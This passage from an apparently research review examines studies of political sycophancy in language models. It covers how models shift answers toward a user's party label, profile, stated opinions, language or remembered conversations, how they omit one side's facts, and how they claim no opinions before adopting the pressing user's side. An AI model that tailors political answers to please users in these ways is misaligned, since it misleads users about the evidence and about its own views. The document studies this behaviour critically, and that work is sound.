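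The Brazilian study also gives a reason for caution about comparisons that start from a model's default answers. Language models wrote the study's pairs of opposing statements, and one statement in a pair might be more persuasive than the other. Zero on the study's scale therefore may not be the political centre, and the researchers put more weight on how far the answers swing between users than on where the models start. The claim that models bend mostly toward conservatives needs the same caution, because it relies on measuring shifts in both directions from a default that may not be neutral.

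An older informal test posted on the forum LessWrong, *evaluating llama 3 for political sycophancy*, reported only hints that two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 adjusted their answers to the user, especially to Republican views, and called for a larger dataset. Taken together, the evidence shows that current models can move a long way toward a conservative asker, but not that they are generally eight times as willing to accommodate conservatives as progressives.

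### Who does the model think is asking by default?

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the progressive asker may have changed the answers little because the models already assumed they were answering someone similar, whom the paper calls the inferred auditor. In their view, the models lean left by default partly to accommodate a researcher they expect to want left-leaning answers.

To test this, they took the 30 most partisan survey questions and asked each model which option "the person asking this question wants to hear", then asked for its own answer. Under the default prompt, the models named the option Democrats favour as the one the asker wanted 75% of the time, and the option Republicans favour 11% of the time. They named the Democratic option 87% of the time for the progressive asker and 19% of the time for the conservative asker. So the models reported similar expectations for an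 unidentified asker and a declared progressive.

Törnberg and Schimmel treat these replies as evidence about behaviour, since a model's account of its reasoning can differ from the computation that produced its answer. But the models' own answers leaned toward Democrats at about the same rate, so a model may have attributed to the asker the option it was going to choose anyway. A model might also predict that a researcher wants the correct answer, and then name the option it takes to be correct. The probe can't separate these possibilities, because each reply contained both the expectation and the answer.

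The models' descriptions of the asker don't clearly support the explanation either. Nearly all were of a researcher, pollster or academic, but the imagined asker's average ideology was 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). Törnberg and Schimmel call this slightly left of centre, though it is only 0.1 below the midpoint of 4.

A more direct test is to tell the model that the asker is somebody else. If models lean as they do by default largely to suit an imagined academic, the lean should weaken when the asker is an ordinary member of the public. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the same 30 questions with three such askers: "an ordinary American answering a survey", a student doing civics homework and a retiree who had received a survey in the post. The table gives each model's average distance from Democrats, so a higher number means more conservative answers.

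| Model | Progressive Democrat | Default | Student | Retiree | Ordinary American | Conservative Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.173 | 0.258 | 0.269 | 0.314 | 0.324 | 0.675 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.189 | 0.297 | 0.238 | 0.261 | 0.272 | 0.804 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.276 | 0.269 | 0.282 | 0.296 | 0.645 |
| GPT-5 | 0.186 | 0.172 | 0.231 | 0.285 | 0.315 | 0.816 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.222 | 0.313 | 0.288 | 0.283 | 0.307 | 0.653 |
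| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.168 | 0.216 | 0.191 | 0.301 | 0.225 | 0.748 |

On average, the ordinary American moved the answers 0.035 to the right and the retiree moved them 0.032, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. The student made almost no difference. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models may treat "ordinary American" and "retiree" as mildly conservative, or that the default answers may be slightly to the left of those a typical citizen would get.

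GPT-5 differed from the other five models in ways the averages don't show. It moved 0.143 to the right for the ordinary American and 0.113 for the retiree, and its default answers were slightly closer to Democrats than its answers to the declared progressive. The other models moved by an average of about 0.02 or less for each of the three civilians, and DeepSeek-R1 moved left for all of them. With 30 questions and two attempts at each, these differences are only suggestive. They are consistent with GPT-5 inferring by default that the asker is an auditor, but they give little reason to think that the other models' default lean depends on such an inference.

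Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge they haven't shown that the lean would disappear under a neutral prompt, and they doubt that anyone can specify such a prompt, since any wording suggests some kind of asker. They have strong evidence that the answers change when the asker identifies as conservative, but their evidence that the default answers are a response to an imagined academic is suggestive at best. The civilian results are mildly reassuring for someone who reads "my answers lean left" as a description of how the model treats an ordinary, unidentified user.

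### A political profile compared with a stated opinion

Törnberg and Schimmel's asker gave a political label but no opinion, whereas Timoneda's user gave only opinions. Fu and colleagues varied labels and opinions separately, so their study can test whether the models that respond to one also respond to the other.

The study began with 450 policy dilemmas covering the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. GPT-4.1 wrote the dilemmas, and American annotators agreed with its labels for the left and right sides on 93.5% of them. For each dilemma, GPT-4.1 also wrote a short news item with evidence for both sides. One reported that after a city raised its minimum wage, low-wage workers' hourly earnings rose by 20%, while 12% of small businesses said they had moved operations elsewhere. The model being tested had to give an opinion on the news item in up to 200 words.

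Each model saw the item in four conditions: alone, with a political profile of the user, with the user's opinion, and with both. The profiles described nine groups from Pew's 2021 typology of the American public, from the Progressive Left to Faith and Flag Conservatives. The opinions were written in the first person. On the minimum wage, the left-leaning user stressed the pay rise and the right-leaning user stressed the businesses leaving. Three other language models scored each response from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right), and Fu and colleagues averaged the scores.

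All 13 models moved toward the politics of the profile when the user gave no opinion, but by very different amounts. Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, moved up to nine points to the right for right-leaning profiles and about seven to the left for left-leaning ones, a gap of 15.8 points. The gap was 14.4 for GLM-4.7, 4.6 for Llama 3.3 and 4.0 for Mistral Small 3.2. The large movements in both directions are further reason to suspect that the lopsided result in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment depends on its questions.

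When the user stated an opinion without a profile, the order of the models nearly reversed. Llama's responses to right-leaning and left-leaning opinions were 10.3 points apart, and Mistral's were 8.3 points apart. Qwen3-32B hardly moved, with a gap of 1.1. Kimi's responses leaned left when the user argued from the right and right when the user argued from the left, with a gap of −5.2. Kimi may have been adding considerations that the user had left out, much as Claude argued for exceptions when Timoneda's user demanded a total ban on abortion.

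Fu and colleagues ranked the 13 models by their sensitivity to stated opinions and by their sensitivity to user profiles. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.76, where −1 would mean that one was the exact reverse of the other. A test that used only stated opinions would rate Kimi as resistant to accommodation, although a profile moved it more than any other model. A study of self-reports could have the same problem, because a model might keep the same self-placement when a user argues with it but change it when the user's profile says "conservative".

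Thirteen models are enough to show that a model's sensitivity to a user's profile can differ from its sensitivity to the user's opinion, but not to rank each model reliably. The two cues also appeared in different places, the profile in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, and the opinion in the user's message. Fu and colleagues checked whether this mattered by swapping the positions for two models on 30 items. Qwen still responded to the profile and Llama still responded to the opinion, so position can't be the whole explanation for those two effects. The check doesn't show whether the ranking of all 13 models would have been the same, since they tested each of the two models only on the cue they took it to be more sensitive to.

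The profiles also contained more than a label. The one for Faith and Flag Conservatives includes restrictive views on abortion and same-sex marriage, a preference for military strength over diplomacy, and strong support for Donald Trump. A model given this profile hardly needed to infer the user's views on military spending. The prompt also described the model as "providing an analysis for a user whose background is provided below", which a model could easily read as an invitation to tailor the analysis. Törnberg and Schimmel's single sentence is a cleaner test of a label alone, though a model could also take it as a request for a conservative answer.

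Models don't seem to move steadily further right as the profile becomes more conservative. Six of the 13 moved 1.2 to 4.0 points less for Faith and Flag Conservatives than for Committed Conservatives, a less extreme group. Fu and colleagues looked at some of the responses and found that these models had become more detached, treating the profile as a group to analyse rather than as the person they were addressing. A model can therefore fail to accommodate an asker because it hasn't connected the cue with them.

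### When the user gives both

Most people who mention their politics also say what they think about the issue, so the condition that combines a political profile with a stated opinion is closer to ordinary conversation. In this condition, almost every model moved toward the user's stated opinion. The average size of the shift, ignoring direction, ranged from 3.8 to 7.1 points across models. It would have ranged from 6.6 to 10.5 if the separate effects of the profile and the opinion had added up. The combined shift was usually close to the larger of the two separate shifts, so adding the other cue made little difference.

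Some shortfall is unsurprising when the profile and the opinion point in opposite directions, but it also appeared when they agreed, with average shifts of 5.4 to 6.4 points. This may be partly due to how the shifts were measured. Two responses to the same news item will differ a little even if a cue has no effect, and because the measure ignores direction, every such difference counts as a positive shift. Adding the two separate shifts counts this variation twice. The opinions also differed between conditions, because GPT-4.1 rewrote them in the voice of each political group for the combined condition. The finding that a second cue adds little is plausible, but these figures can't establish the exact amount.

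The results are more striking when the user's profile and stated opinion conflict. When a user whose profile said "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi's responses moved 6.9 points to the right and those of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B moved 6.8. Both models appear to have given more weight to what conservatives usually think than to what the user had just said. If so, this is an unusual form of flattery, because the answer would disagree with the user.

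Some passages in the conflicting condition may not express the opinion they were meant to, however. Fu and colleagues print one that is supposed to give a right-leaning opinion on family leave from a member of the Outsider Left, another of the nine groups. It mentions that some parents negotiate flexible arrangements with their employers, but it describes them as lucky and ends with a call for paid leave to become a right. Most readers would call that a left-wing opinion. If other passages have the same fault, a model that seems to ignore the user's opinion may only be responding to the opinion the passage expresses. Annotators checked a sample of these passages for invented facts and for whether they reflected the assigned group, which they clearly did in 78.3% of ratings. Fu and colleagues report a check of the intended political direction only for the passages written without a group identity,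 where annotators identified it correctly every time.

The user's opinion also changed how one-sided the responses were. The judges marked 18% of responses to the news item alone as treating one position as the only defensible one, compared with 30% when the prompt added a profile, 38% when it added an opinion and 49% when it added both. The shares of responses that left out one side's facts were 9%, 20%, 28% and 39%, respectively. A profile therefore moved the models' stance with fewer visible signs of bias than an opinion did. The prompt also told the models not to mention the user's persona or social category, so a user reading a single response would have been unlikely to notice that his profile had shaped it.

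### Giving the model a political character of its own

Some developers instruct an assistant to play a character, and one might expect a character with firm political views to resist the user's influence. Fu and colleagues tested this on five models. They told each model to play a member of the Outsider Left, the centrist Stressed Sideliners, or the Faith and Flag Conservatives, and repeated all four conditions.

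A model told to be a conservative started further to the right, but its answers still shifted with the user about as much as they did without an assigned character. Differences between characters accounted for 11–25% of the variance in the models' scores, and for three of the five models the character mattered more than the user's profile or opinion. Whether a model had a character at all explained at most 1.3% of the variance in how far the user could move it.

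"I am a conservative" could be a fair description of such a model's assigned character at the start and still tell a progressive user little about the answers she will get. The experiment collected only opinions on the news, so it doesn't show whether the model's description of itself matches the assigned character throughout or changes with the user.

### How far to trust the scores

Törnberg and Schimmel could score multiple-choice answers by a fixed rule, but the format forced models to pick from options they might not choose in conversation. Fu and colleagues let the models write freely, so they had to rely on language models to judge the answers. The three judges were GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6-27B, and the first two were also among the 13 models tested.

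The judges agreed closely about the responses to the news item alone, with correlations of at least 0.91 between their rankings. They agreed less about the shifts that Fu and colleagues were trying to measure, with correlations of at least 0.62 for shifts caused by a profile and from 0.38 to 0.76 when the user gave both a profile and an opinion. Fu and colleagues advise caution about the exact sizes of the shifts and the ranking of models when the user gave both.

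Three volunteers from the researchers' laboratory also rated 100 responses from that condition. The correlation between the human and model ratings was 0.626, so the model ratings account for about 39% of the variation in the human ones. That is enough to trust the general direction of an average over hundreds of responses, but not the score of any one response.

Even mild text can receive a large score. In one printed example, a conservative user complained to Llama about the cost of air-quality rules to local manufacturers. Llama said the rules could burden small businesses and families, called them well-intentioned, and suggested an approach that considered both the environment and the local economy. The judges gave this response +8.5, in the band for text that explicitly prioritises right-leaning values, though many readers would put it only moderately right of centre.

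Fu and colleagues rely on differences between conditions for this reason. If the judges exaggerate every response to the same degree, the models can still be compared, even though the number of points doesn't mean much. The reversal between Llama and Kimi is large enough to remain despite a good deal of such error. But a shift of seven or nine points doesn't show that a model crossed most of the American political spectrum.

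## Nationality, language and remembered conversations as cues

Few people begin a conversation with an assistant by stating their politics. They give less direct cues, such as writing in Portuguese or English, saying "illegal immigrants" or "undocumented migrants", or mentioning where they grew up. Their accounts may also hold months of old conversations. Researchers have tested several of these cues, but almost all of this work measured models' answers on policy or the information they gave about elections. A study of long arguments in Brazilian Portuguese comes closest to measuring how models describe their own politics, because it also tracked what happened when a model said it had no opinions and the user kept asking.

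### Word choice and biographies

*Framing the Narrative* compares three kinds of cue on the same ten models. The researchers took questions from national election surveys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, on topics such as immigration, gun control and the war in Gaza. They used the models' answers to these questions as a baseline. They then changed the terminology, built a political assumption into the question, or put a short biography of the user in front of it. They scored the answers on a five-point scale, where higher numbers broadly meant liberal answers.

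Swapping one side's vocabulary for the other's moved the answers by 0.74 points on average, and swapping the assumptions moved them by 1.14 points. The second figure is harder to interpret because the multiple-choice version presented the opposing assumptions as separate statements. A model could agree, without contradicting itself, both that immigration strains public services and that it helps the economy grow, but the scoring would count this as a shift.

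The terminology test changed the wording of each question but kept the underlying question the same. The seven open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) switched sides on the issue in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 4.2% for the three closed models. Among the closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in less than 1%. A switch doesn't prove that the model had formed an impression of the asker. The term "illegal immigrants" implies something about the migrants as well as about the speaker's politics, and the model may have been responding to what it implies about the migrants.

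The 2,700 biographies varied the user's political ideology, race, gender, age and education. Only ideology had much effect on the answers, and the effects of the other traits were small and inconsistent. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.83 to 1.48 for the open-weight models. When a biography states the user's ideology, a model has little need to infer it from race or education, so the experiment may understate the effect those traits would have on their own. The researchers left Gemini out of this comparison because it gave a usable rating for only 59% of the biography prompts, and it failed more often with conservative users.

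Liberal wording moved answers 0.74 points from the survey baseline, while conservative wording moved them only 0.23 points. This imbalance is the reverse of the one in Törnberg and Schimmel's party-label results. The baseline may not be a true midpoint, since a survey question and a loaded statement on the same topic can differ in more than their slant. Even so, the result is another reason to doubt that models in general shift their answers more for conservatives.

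Terminology had nearly the same effect whichever of the three countries' surveys and politics a question came from, averaging 0.91 to 0.97 points on multiple-choice questions. The biographies didn't vary the user's nationality, so this result doesn't show whether an Australian and an American would get different answers to the same question.

### Three ways a country can enter the prompt

Suppose three people ask a model who should govern the Falkland Islands, which Britain governs and Argentina claims as the Malvinas. The first writes in English and says she is from Argentina. The second writes in Spanish and does not say where he is from. The third asks the model to answer as an Argentine would.

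Only the first user has stated a nationality. The Spanish question could come from Madrid or Mexico City, so it is weak evidence of the user's country, although "Malvinas" is itself a loaded term. The request to answer as an Argentine instructs the model to play a part. If the model then supports Argentina's claim, it is following that instruction, and we learn little about how it treats Argentines.

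Most of the evidence concerns the language of the question or a role assigned to the model. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe an experiment in which Helwe and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the Political Compass in 33 languages and also assigned them nationalities from the 50 most populous countries. A model's scores spread about two and a half times as far from their average when the language changed as when the assigned nationality changed. Helwe and colleagues used machine translations, so some of this spread may come from the translated questions.

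The same difficulty affects any comparison between languages. If a model scores further left in Spanish than in English, it may be drawing on different training text, or the Spanish statements may be easier for the left to agree with. Levy Yeyati and colleagues tried to rule out some of these explanations when they compared English, Spanish and French. They submitted each statement separately, so that one answer couldn't influence the next, and four times in each language, to see how much the answers varied by chance. They then repeated the test with independent Spanish and French translations, with paraphrases in all three languages, and with a different political questionnaire.

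The broad pattern persisted with the new translations, so the official ones can't be the only cause. But the size of particular shifts, and sometimes their direction, changed with the wording or the questionnaire. Levy Yeyati and colleagues conclude that an audit measures a model's position under a given language and instrument, and they don't claim that a model has separate English and Spanish politics. Their design can't fully separate how the model behaves in a language from how the questions read in that language. It also can't show whether a Spanish prompt makes the model infer anything about who is asking.

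Some comparisons find hardly any effect of language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a study by Weeber and colleagues (2026) that used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in German, English, French, Spanish and Italian. The study kept only the six models, out of 15, that passed its checks for consistent answers, and found very few significant differences between languages. The exceptions included more support for environmental protection in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. The study was more likely to find little effect because the languages are closely related and the models were unusually consistent, but it shows that a change of language need not change a model's political lean.

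Language also affects how models describe politicians. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 politically prominent people and then rated how positive each description was. The ratings differed between the six official UN languages, and between models from Arabic countries, China, Russia and the West. These results suggest that the language effect extends beyond questionnaires, although the descriptions are neither self-reports nor answers about policy.

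None of these studies isolates the effect of nationality when, for example, an Argentine writes in English. Timoneda's conversations about Catalan independence concerned a territorial question, but his scripted user stated an opinion, not a nationality. In *Framing the Narrative*, the war in Gaza produced the largest terminology effect of any topic, at 1.10 points, compared with 0.28 for immigration. So a model's answers about a territorial conflict can change when the user's wording favours one side, but this doesn't show whether "I'm from Argentina" has a similar effect. The weak results for race, age and gender are a poor guide, because nationality predicts views on a territorial dispute far better than age predicts views on taxes. A test of this would keep the language and wording fixed and change only the stated nationality.

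### Memory in people's own accounts

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested the effect of remembered conversations in real accounts. It published preliminary results on its blog on 9 November 2026 and warned that the numbers may change.

Between 31 October and 3 November, just before the midterm elections, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent each question four times through the user's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so the repeats let the researchers compare the effect of memory with this ordinary variation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated every answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side), with no indication of which answers were produced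 with memory on.

Answers shifted toward the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, which the researchers roughly convert to less than a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. When they compared answers to the same question written with and without memory, the answer with memory scored at least a point closer to the user's party in 19% of comparisons and at least a point further from it in 14%. A user who compared two such answers would therefore be unlikely to notice a consistent lean toward his party.

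Democrats' answers moved 0.11 standard deviations toward the Democratic side and Republicans' answers moved 0.08 toward the Republican side, though the Republican shift is not statistically clear on its own. The largest shift was on voting advice for Democrats (0.24) and on local election news for Republicans (0.31). There were eight comparisons, across two parties and four kinds of question, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

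The judges found that ChatGPT outright recommended how to vote in only two of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. Two cases are too few to attribute to memory, since both would have memory on about a quarter of the time by chance. One printed example does show how much a single answer can change. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked for voting advice. The answer scored 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on, when it recommended the Democratic candidate. In the other printed example, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs got an answer that scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on. That answer became balanced by moving toward the user's party, so such a shift doesn't always make an answer more biased.

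The researchers also counted which candidate each answer named first, a measure that requires no judge. For Democratic users, turning memory on reduced the share of answers naming the Republican first from 56% to 48%. For Republican users, the share fell from 59% to 56%, which could be chance.

With memory off, ChatGPT often still has access to the user's full name, approximate location and some usage information. Comparing its answers with memory on and off therefore measures what memory adds, and could miss accommodation to cues present in both settings. The audit's questions concerned candidates, the administration, voting and local news, so it has no results on self-reports. Adding "Where do you stand politically?" would have shown whether memory also changes how ChatGPT describes its own politics.

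### When the model has worked out the user's politics

An average over 160 accounts combines people whose past conversations reveal their politics with people who may have asked only for recipes. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) checked how much information the model had about each person.

Jain and colleagues had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, for whatever they would normally ask. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, on subjects such as coursework, health and travel. The researchers then asked GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to explain one policy the American government could adopt on each of ten topics, including abortion, immigration and taxes. For each topic, each student saw one explanation written with their conversation history and one written without it, and rated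 how similar each was to their political views, from 1 to 4.

The history alone did not reliably change the ratings. The average rose by 0.18 for Claude and fell by 0.04 for GPT-4.1 Mini, and either result could easily be chance. Both models also guessed each student's politics, and the students graded the guesses. When the guess was better, the explanation written with the history was closer to the student's views. Students who called the guess "very accurate" gave ratings about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 points higher for GPT-4.1 Mini than students whose politics the model declined to guess.

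This fits the idea that a model has to recognise the user's politics before it can accommodate them, but the evidence is correlational. Students who rate generously might say that both the guess and the explanation match their views well, and the regression doesn't fully separate that habit from an effect of the history. Students rated the two explanations differently 48% of the time. Without two explanations written under the same conditions, as in the Princeton audit, we can't tell how many of these differences came from the history rather than ordinary variation between answers.

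Students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's guess at least somewhat accurate in only 71% of cases, and Claude's in only 45%. Both models worked from the same conversations, so the strength of a cue depends on the model as well as on what the user has revealed.

Jain and colleagues also found that models can become more agreeable for reasons unrelated to the user. They asked five models for advice about personal conflicts in which the asker had behaved badly, and measured how often the replies didn't suggest any wrongdoing. Adding unrelated, artificial conversations to the prompt raised that rate by 15 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's rate rose by 12 points when it had the user's full conversations, but by 45 points when it had a short profile of the user and an instruction to personalise. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either. Jain and colleagues didn't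 test profiles on the political questions, but these results suggest that a summary labelled as information about the user may be a stronger cue than the conversations behind it.

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* describes an attempt to get ChatGPT to create such summaries for two invented users with new accounts, one with typically Republican views on abortion, gun rights, vaccination and diversity programmes, and one with typically Democratic views. Stating these views up to ten times added nothing to ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT first saved a note after discussing abortion with the Democratic user, and the note began by describing her as a strong supporter of abortion rights. It then saved her support for diversity programmes and for gun control on the first mention. It saved nothing from the Republican user's 11 messages about gun rights. ChatGPT could therefore remember much more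 about one real user's politics than another's, even if both had said equally much about them.

The researchers then asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers to the Republican user used the words "economy" and "local" more often, and the answers to the Democratic user used "democracy" and "global" more often. The effect was similar when the same views were entered as custom instructions, a text box in which users describe themselves. The user with no stated views and the Democrat with custom instructions received the most similarly worded answers of any pair. The study used GPT-4o and relied mainly on close reading of answers to a few invented people, so it can show what accommodation through memory looks like but not how large or common it is. As in the Princeton audit, the evidence concerns the model's answers, not its descriptions of its own politics.

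### Asking for an opinion and arguing for one

The Brazilian study *LLMs are ideological chameleons* gave each of 21 models one line about the user, such as "You are talking to a user who identifies with the left", followed by a single statement to agree or disagree with. The study warns about echo chambers but did not test long conversations. The models shifted toward the user most on the economy and public security and least on corruption and democratic institutions. In *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization*, an article from the agency that funded the work, La Banca (2026) adds that the answers omitted facts and opinions that conflict with the user's view. The experiment can't support that claim, because the models could reply only with one of five degrees of agreement.

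Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested longer exchanges in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*. Claude Opus 4.6 played the user in five-turn conversations in Portuguese with 13 models. The 38 topics ranged from abortion and a wealth tax to the shape of the Earth. The simulated user supported a claim, opposed it or was undecided. In the direct version, the user asked for the model's opinion and pressed harder at each turn. In the debate version, a user who had taken a side argued for it and never asked what the model thought. Another language model judged whether the final reply supported the claim, rejected it, stayed balanced or declined to engage.

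Nogueira and colleagues count a model as mirroring the user on a topic if it ends up supporting the claim with a supporter and rejecting it with an opponent. The median model did this on 50% of topics when the user asked for its opinion and on 79% when the user argued. That is an increase by a factor of 1.6, smaller than the two- to threefold increase described in the abstract. The rate more than doubled for only two models, rising from 34% to 95% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 21% to 87% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kimi K2's rate fell from 32% to 24% in debate. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 10% in both versions, and in debate it argued against both users on about a fifth of the topics.

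In a sample of 300 conversations that the judge scored turn by turn, 41% of the models' first replies in debate already took the user's side, and 78% did by the fifth turn. When the user asked directly, the share rose from 22% to 71%. Nogueira and colleagues report that models asked directly typically began by saying that an AI has no personal opinions, then gradually took the user's side.

These self-reports suggest that whether a model denies having views can depend on the user's persistence as well as the user's politics. Even with an undecided user, the models had taken a side 96% of the time by the fourth turn of the direct version. The user's politics then influenced which side the models took. If a model tells one person that it has no opinion and tells another that abortion should be legal, the reason may be that the second person kept asking.

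Timoneda's systems kept refusing for much longer on abortion, with five of the six refusing most of the time through three requests. His user asked without arguing, while Nogueira and colleagues' user became confrontational. Nogueira and colleagues also included settled facts among their topics, and it is easy to take a side on those. Their judge could count an implicit endorsement of the claim as taking a side, so the 96% doesn't mean that the model said "I think" each time. Their study doesn't separately count how often an explicit denial was followed by an explicit opinion.

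A model that yields to an argument may have been persuaded by it rather than accommodating the user. To test this, Nogueira and colleagues took 200 cases in which a model had taken a side when talking to an undecided user, and had three different models argue the opposite side. Claude Opus 4.6 reversed the model's position 71% of the time, and two weaker models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Brazilian Sabiazinho-4, did so 59% of the time. The user's side was the same in each comparison, so the difference suggests that the arguments mattered, though even the weaker arguers succeeded in most cases. When the model had started with no position, the strongest arguer succeeded 84% of the time and the weakest 77%, a gap of only about six points.

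The debate scores may also exaggerate how much the models' positions changed. The judge had to assess whether the model conceded, pushed back or stayed balanced, and a polite reply to a good argument can look like a concession. Repeating the same conversation gave the same verdict only 79% of the time, so a single model's result on a single topic is unreliable. The overall rise from asking to arguing is more reliable.

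The opinion a model gives when asked directly may not match what it does in an argument. A model's overall pattern across the three users differed between the direct and debate versions on 24% to 74% of topics, depending on the model. Mistral Large 3 had the lowest figure, but only because it mirrored the user in both versions.

### Why the field effect is so much smaller

In *Framing the Narrative*, answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 15–37% of the scale's width. In the Princeton CITP audit, turning on memory moved the answers to Democrats and Republicans 0.19 standard deviations apart, roughly 3% of the width of the judges' scale. The scales measure different things, so the exact ratio between the two gaps isn't meaningful, but the difference in their size is too large to dismiss for that reason.

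The most likely reason is the strength of the cue. In laboratory prompts, the user's ideology appears just before the question, while ChatGPT's memory may contain no politics at all. Suppose, for illustration, that memory revealed the politics of one user in five and shifted only the answers to those users, by half a standard deviation. The average shift across all users would then be 0.10, the figure the Princeton researchers found. Their preliminary results don't show whether the effect was concentrated in this way. That is plausible, because Jain and colleagues found that explanations matched the user's views more closely when the model had guessed those views well. If the effect was concentrated, the small average could conceal a large effect for people who often talk politics with ChatGPT.

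The questions also differed in how much they let a model adapt its answer to the user. A model that must rate its agreement with a statement can accommodate the user only by changing its rating. An answer to "Where do the Senate candidates in Ohio stand on corporate corruption?" has to report what the candidates have said, which is the same for every user. It can still favor one side through emphasis, but not by much without getting the facts wrong. Multiple choice doesn't always produce the larger effect, though. In *Framing the Narrative*, loaded terminology affected multiple-choice answers more than free text for nine of the ten models, while loaded premises affected free text more for eight of the ten.

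Finally, the Princeton researchers tested a product, while most laboratory studies query the model directly through a programming interface. ChatGPT adds its own standing instructions and tools for looking up information, and either could keep an answer from changing. The model inside the product may also adapt its answers to the user less than many of the models researchers test. In the biography experiment, both closed models changed their answers less than every open-weight model did.

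The existing studies differ in the cue, the question and the system all at once, so comparing them doesn't show how much each contributes. Researchers could separate these effects by asking the bare model the Princeton questions with a one-line statement of the user's party, and by giving the laboratory questionnaires to ChatGPT in real accounts with memory on and off.

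## Whether self-descriptions move together with answers

When an assistant's policy answers change with the user, no single self-description can fit them all. Its self-description tracks its answers if both shift in the same direction and by a similar amount from one user to another. It would not track them if, for example, the assistant described itself the same way to everyone, or changed its self-description much more than its answers.

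### Measuring tracking

Let A(u) be the average lean of the answers a model gives to asker u, and S(u) the self-placement it gives the same asker, both on one scale. The gap, S(u) − A(u), is the model's error with that asker. A positive gap means that the model has placed itself to the right of its answers. The slope is how far S moves, on average, when A moves by one point from asker to asker. The usual least-squares formula is

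slope = Σ (A(u) − Ā)(S(u) − S̄) / Σ (A(u) − Ā)²

where Ā and S̄ are the averages over all askers. A model that tracks its answers has a slope near 1.

In the invented example below, a model's answers average −1.2 for a progressive user, −1.0 by default and +0.5 for a conservative user, on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). The last four columns show different ways the model might describe itself.

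| Asker | Lean of answers | Always centrist | Always left | Exaggerated | Shifted right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | −1.2 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| No cue | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Conservative | +0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Slope | | 0 | 0 | about 1.5 | 1 |

"Always centrist" and "always left" both have a slope of 0, because neither label changes. But "always left" is exactly right for the default asker, 0.2 points off for the progressive, and 1.5 points off for the conservative, while "always centrist" is at least a full point off for both the default asker and the progressive. "Shifted right" has a perfect slope but is half a point off for everyone. Readers therefore can't tell from the slope alone whether a given user got an accurate description, or from the default gap alone whether the accurate description changes with the user.

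The exaggerated labels have a slope of 2.55 / 1.73, or about 1.5, but the slope doesn't show that the exaggeration occurs only with the progressive asker. Between the default asker and the conservative, the label and the answers both move by 1.5 points. Between the default asker and the progressive, the label also moves by 1.5 points, but the answers move by only 0.2. Real models might well do this, because the progressive asker in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment moved the answers so little that a model whose label moved equally far toward both sides would exaggerate mainly with progressives. With only a few askers, reporting every pair is better than reporting a single slope.

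A common scale is the hardest part, since there is no agreed way to convert "slightly left of centre" into a Political Compass score. An error that is the same for every asker, such as a questionnaire that scores everyone too far right, changes all the gaps but not the slope, while a stretched or squeezed scale changes both. One remedy would be to ask the model to place well-known politicians on the scale it uses for itself. Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, did this for another purpose with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They asked it about each of three Spanish party leaders 20 times. It placed them at 3, 8 and 9 on a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right), never varying by more than a point, so at least this model uses a left-right scale consistently when it describes other people.

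The slope is also useless when the answers barely move. If a model's answers were −1.02, −1.00 and −0.98 and its self-placements were −0.5, 0 and +0.5, the slope would be 25. This could easily happen in ordinary accounts, given how little ChatGPT's memory moved its answers in the Princeton audit. In that case, a researcher should report the change in self-placement on its own.

A denial of views cannot be placed on the scale. Scoring it as 0 would treat "I have no political opinions" as "I am a centrist", the same mistake that Timoneda found in studies that score refusals at the midpoint. It would be better to count how often each asker gets a denial and calculate the slope from the remaining replies, though those replies may be unusual. For a claim such as "my answers lean left", which gives a direction but no distance, the simplest test is whether the model's answers to that asker do lean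 left.

### Direct evidence

Direct evidence on tracking seems scarce. An experiment could provide it by having different askers ask the same model policy questions as well as a question such as "Where do you stand politically?", "Which party would you vote for?" or "Are you biased?" The experiments by Timoneda, by Fu and colleagues, and by Törnberg and Schimmel varied the asker but weren't designed to test tracking, and none reports S(u) for any model. Other researchers may have tested it, perhaps as a minor item in a study of something else.

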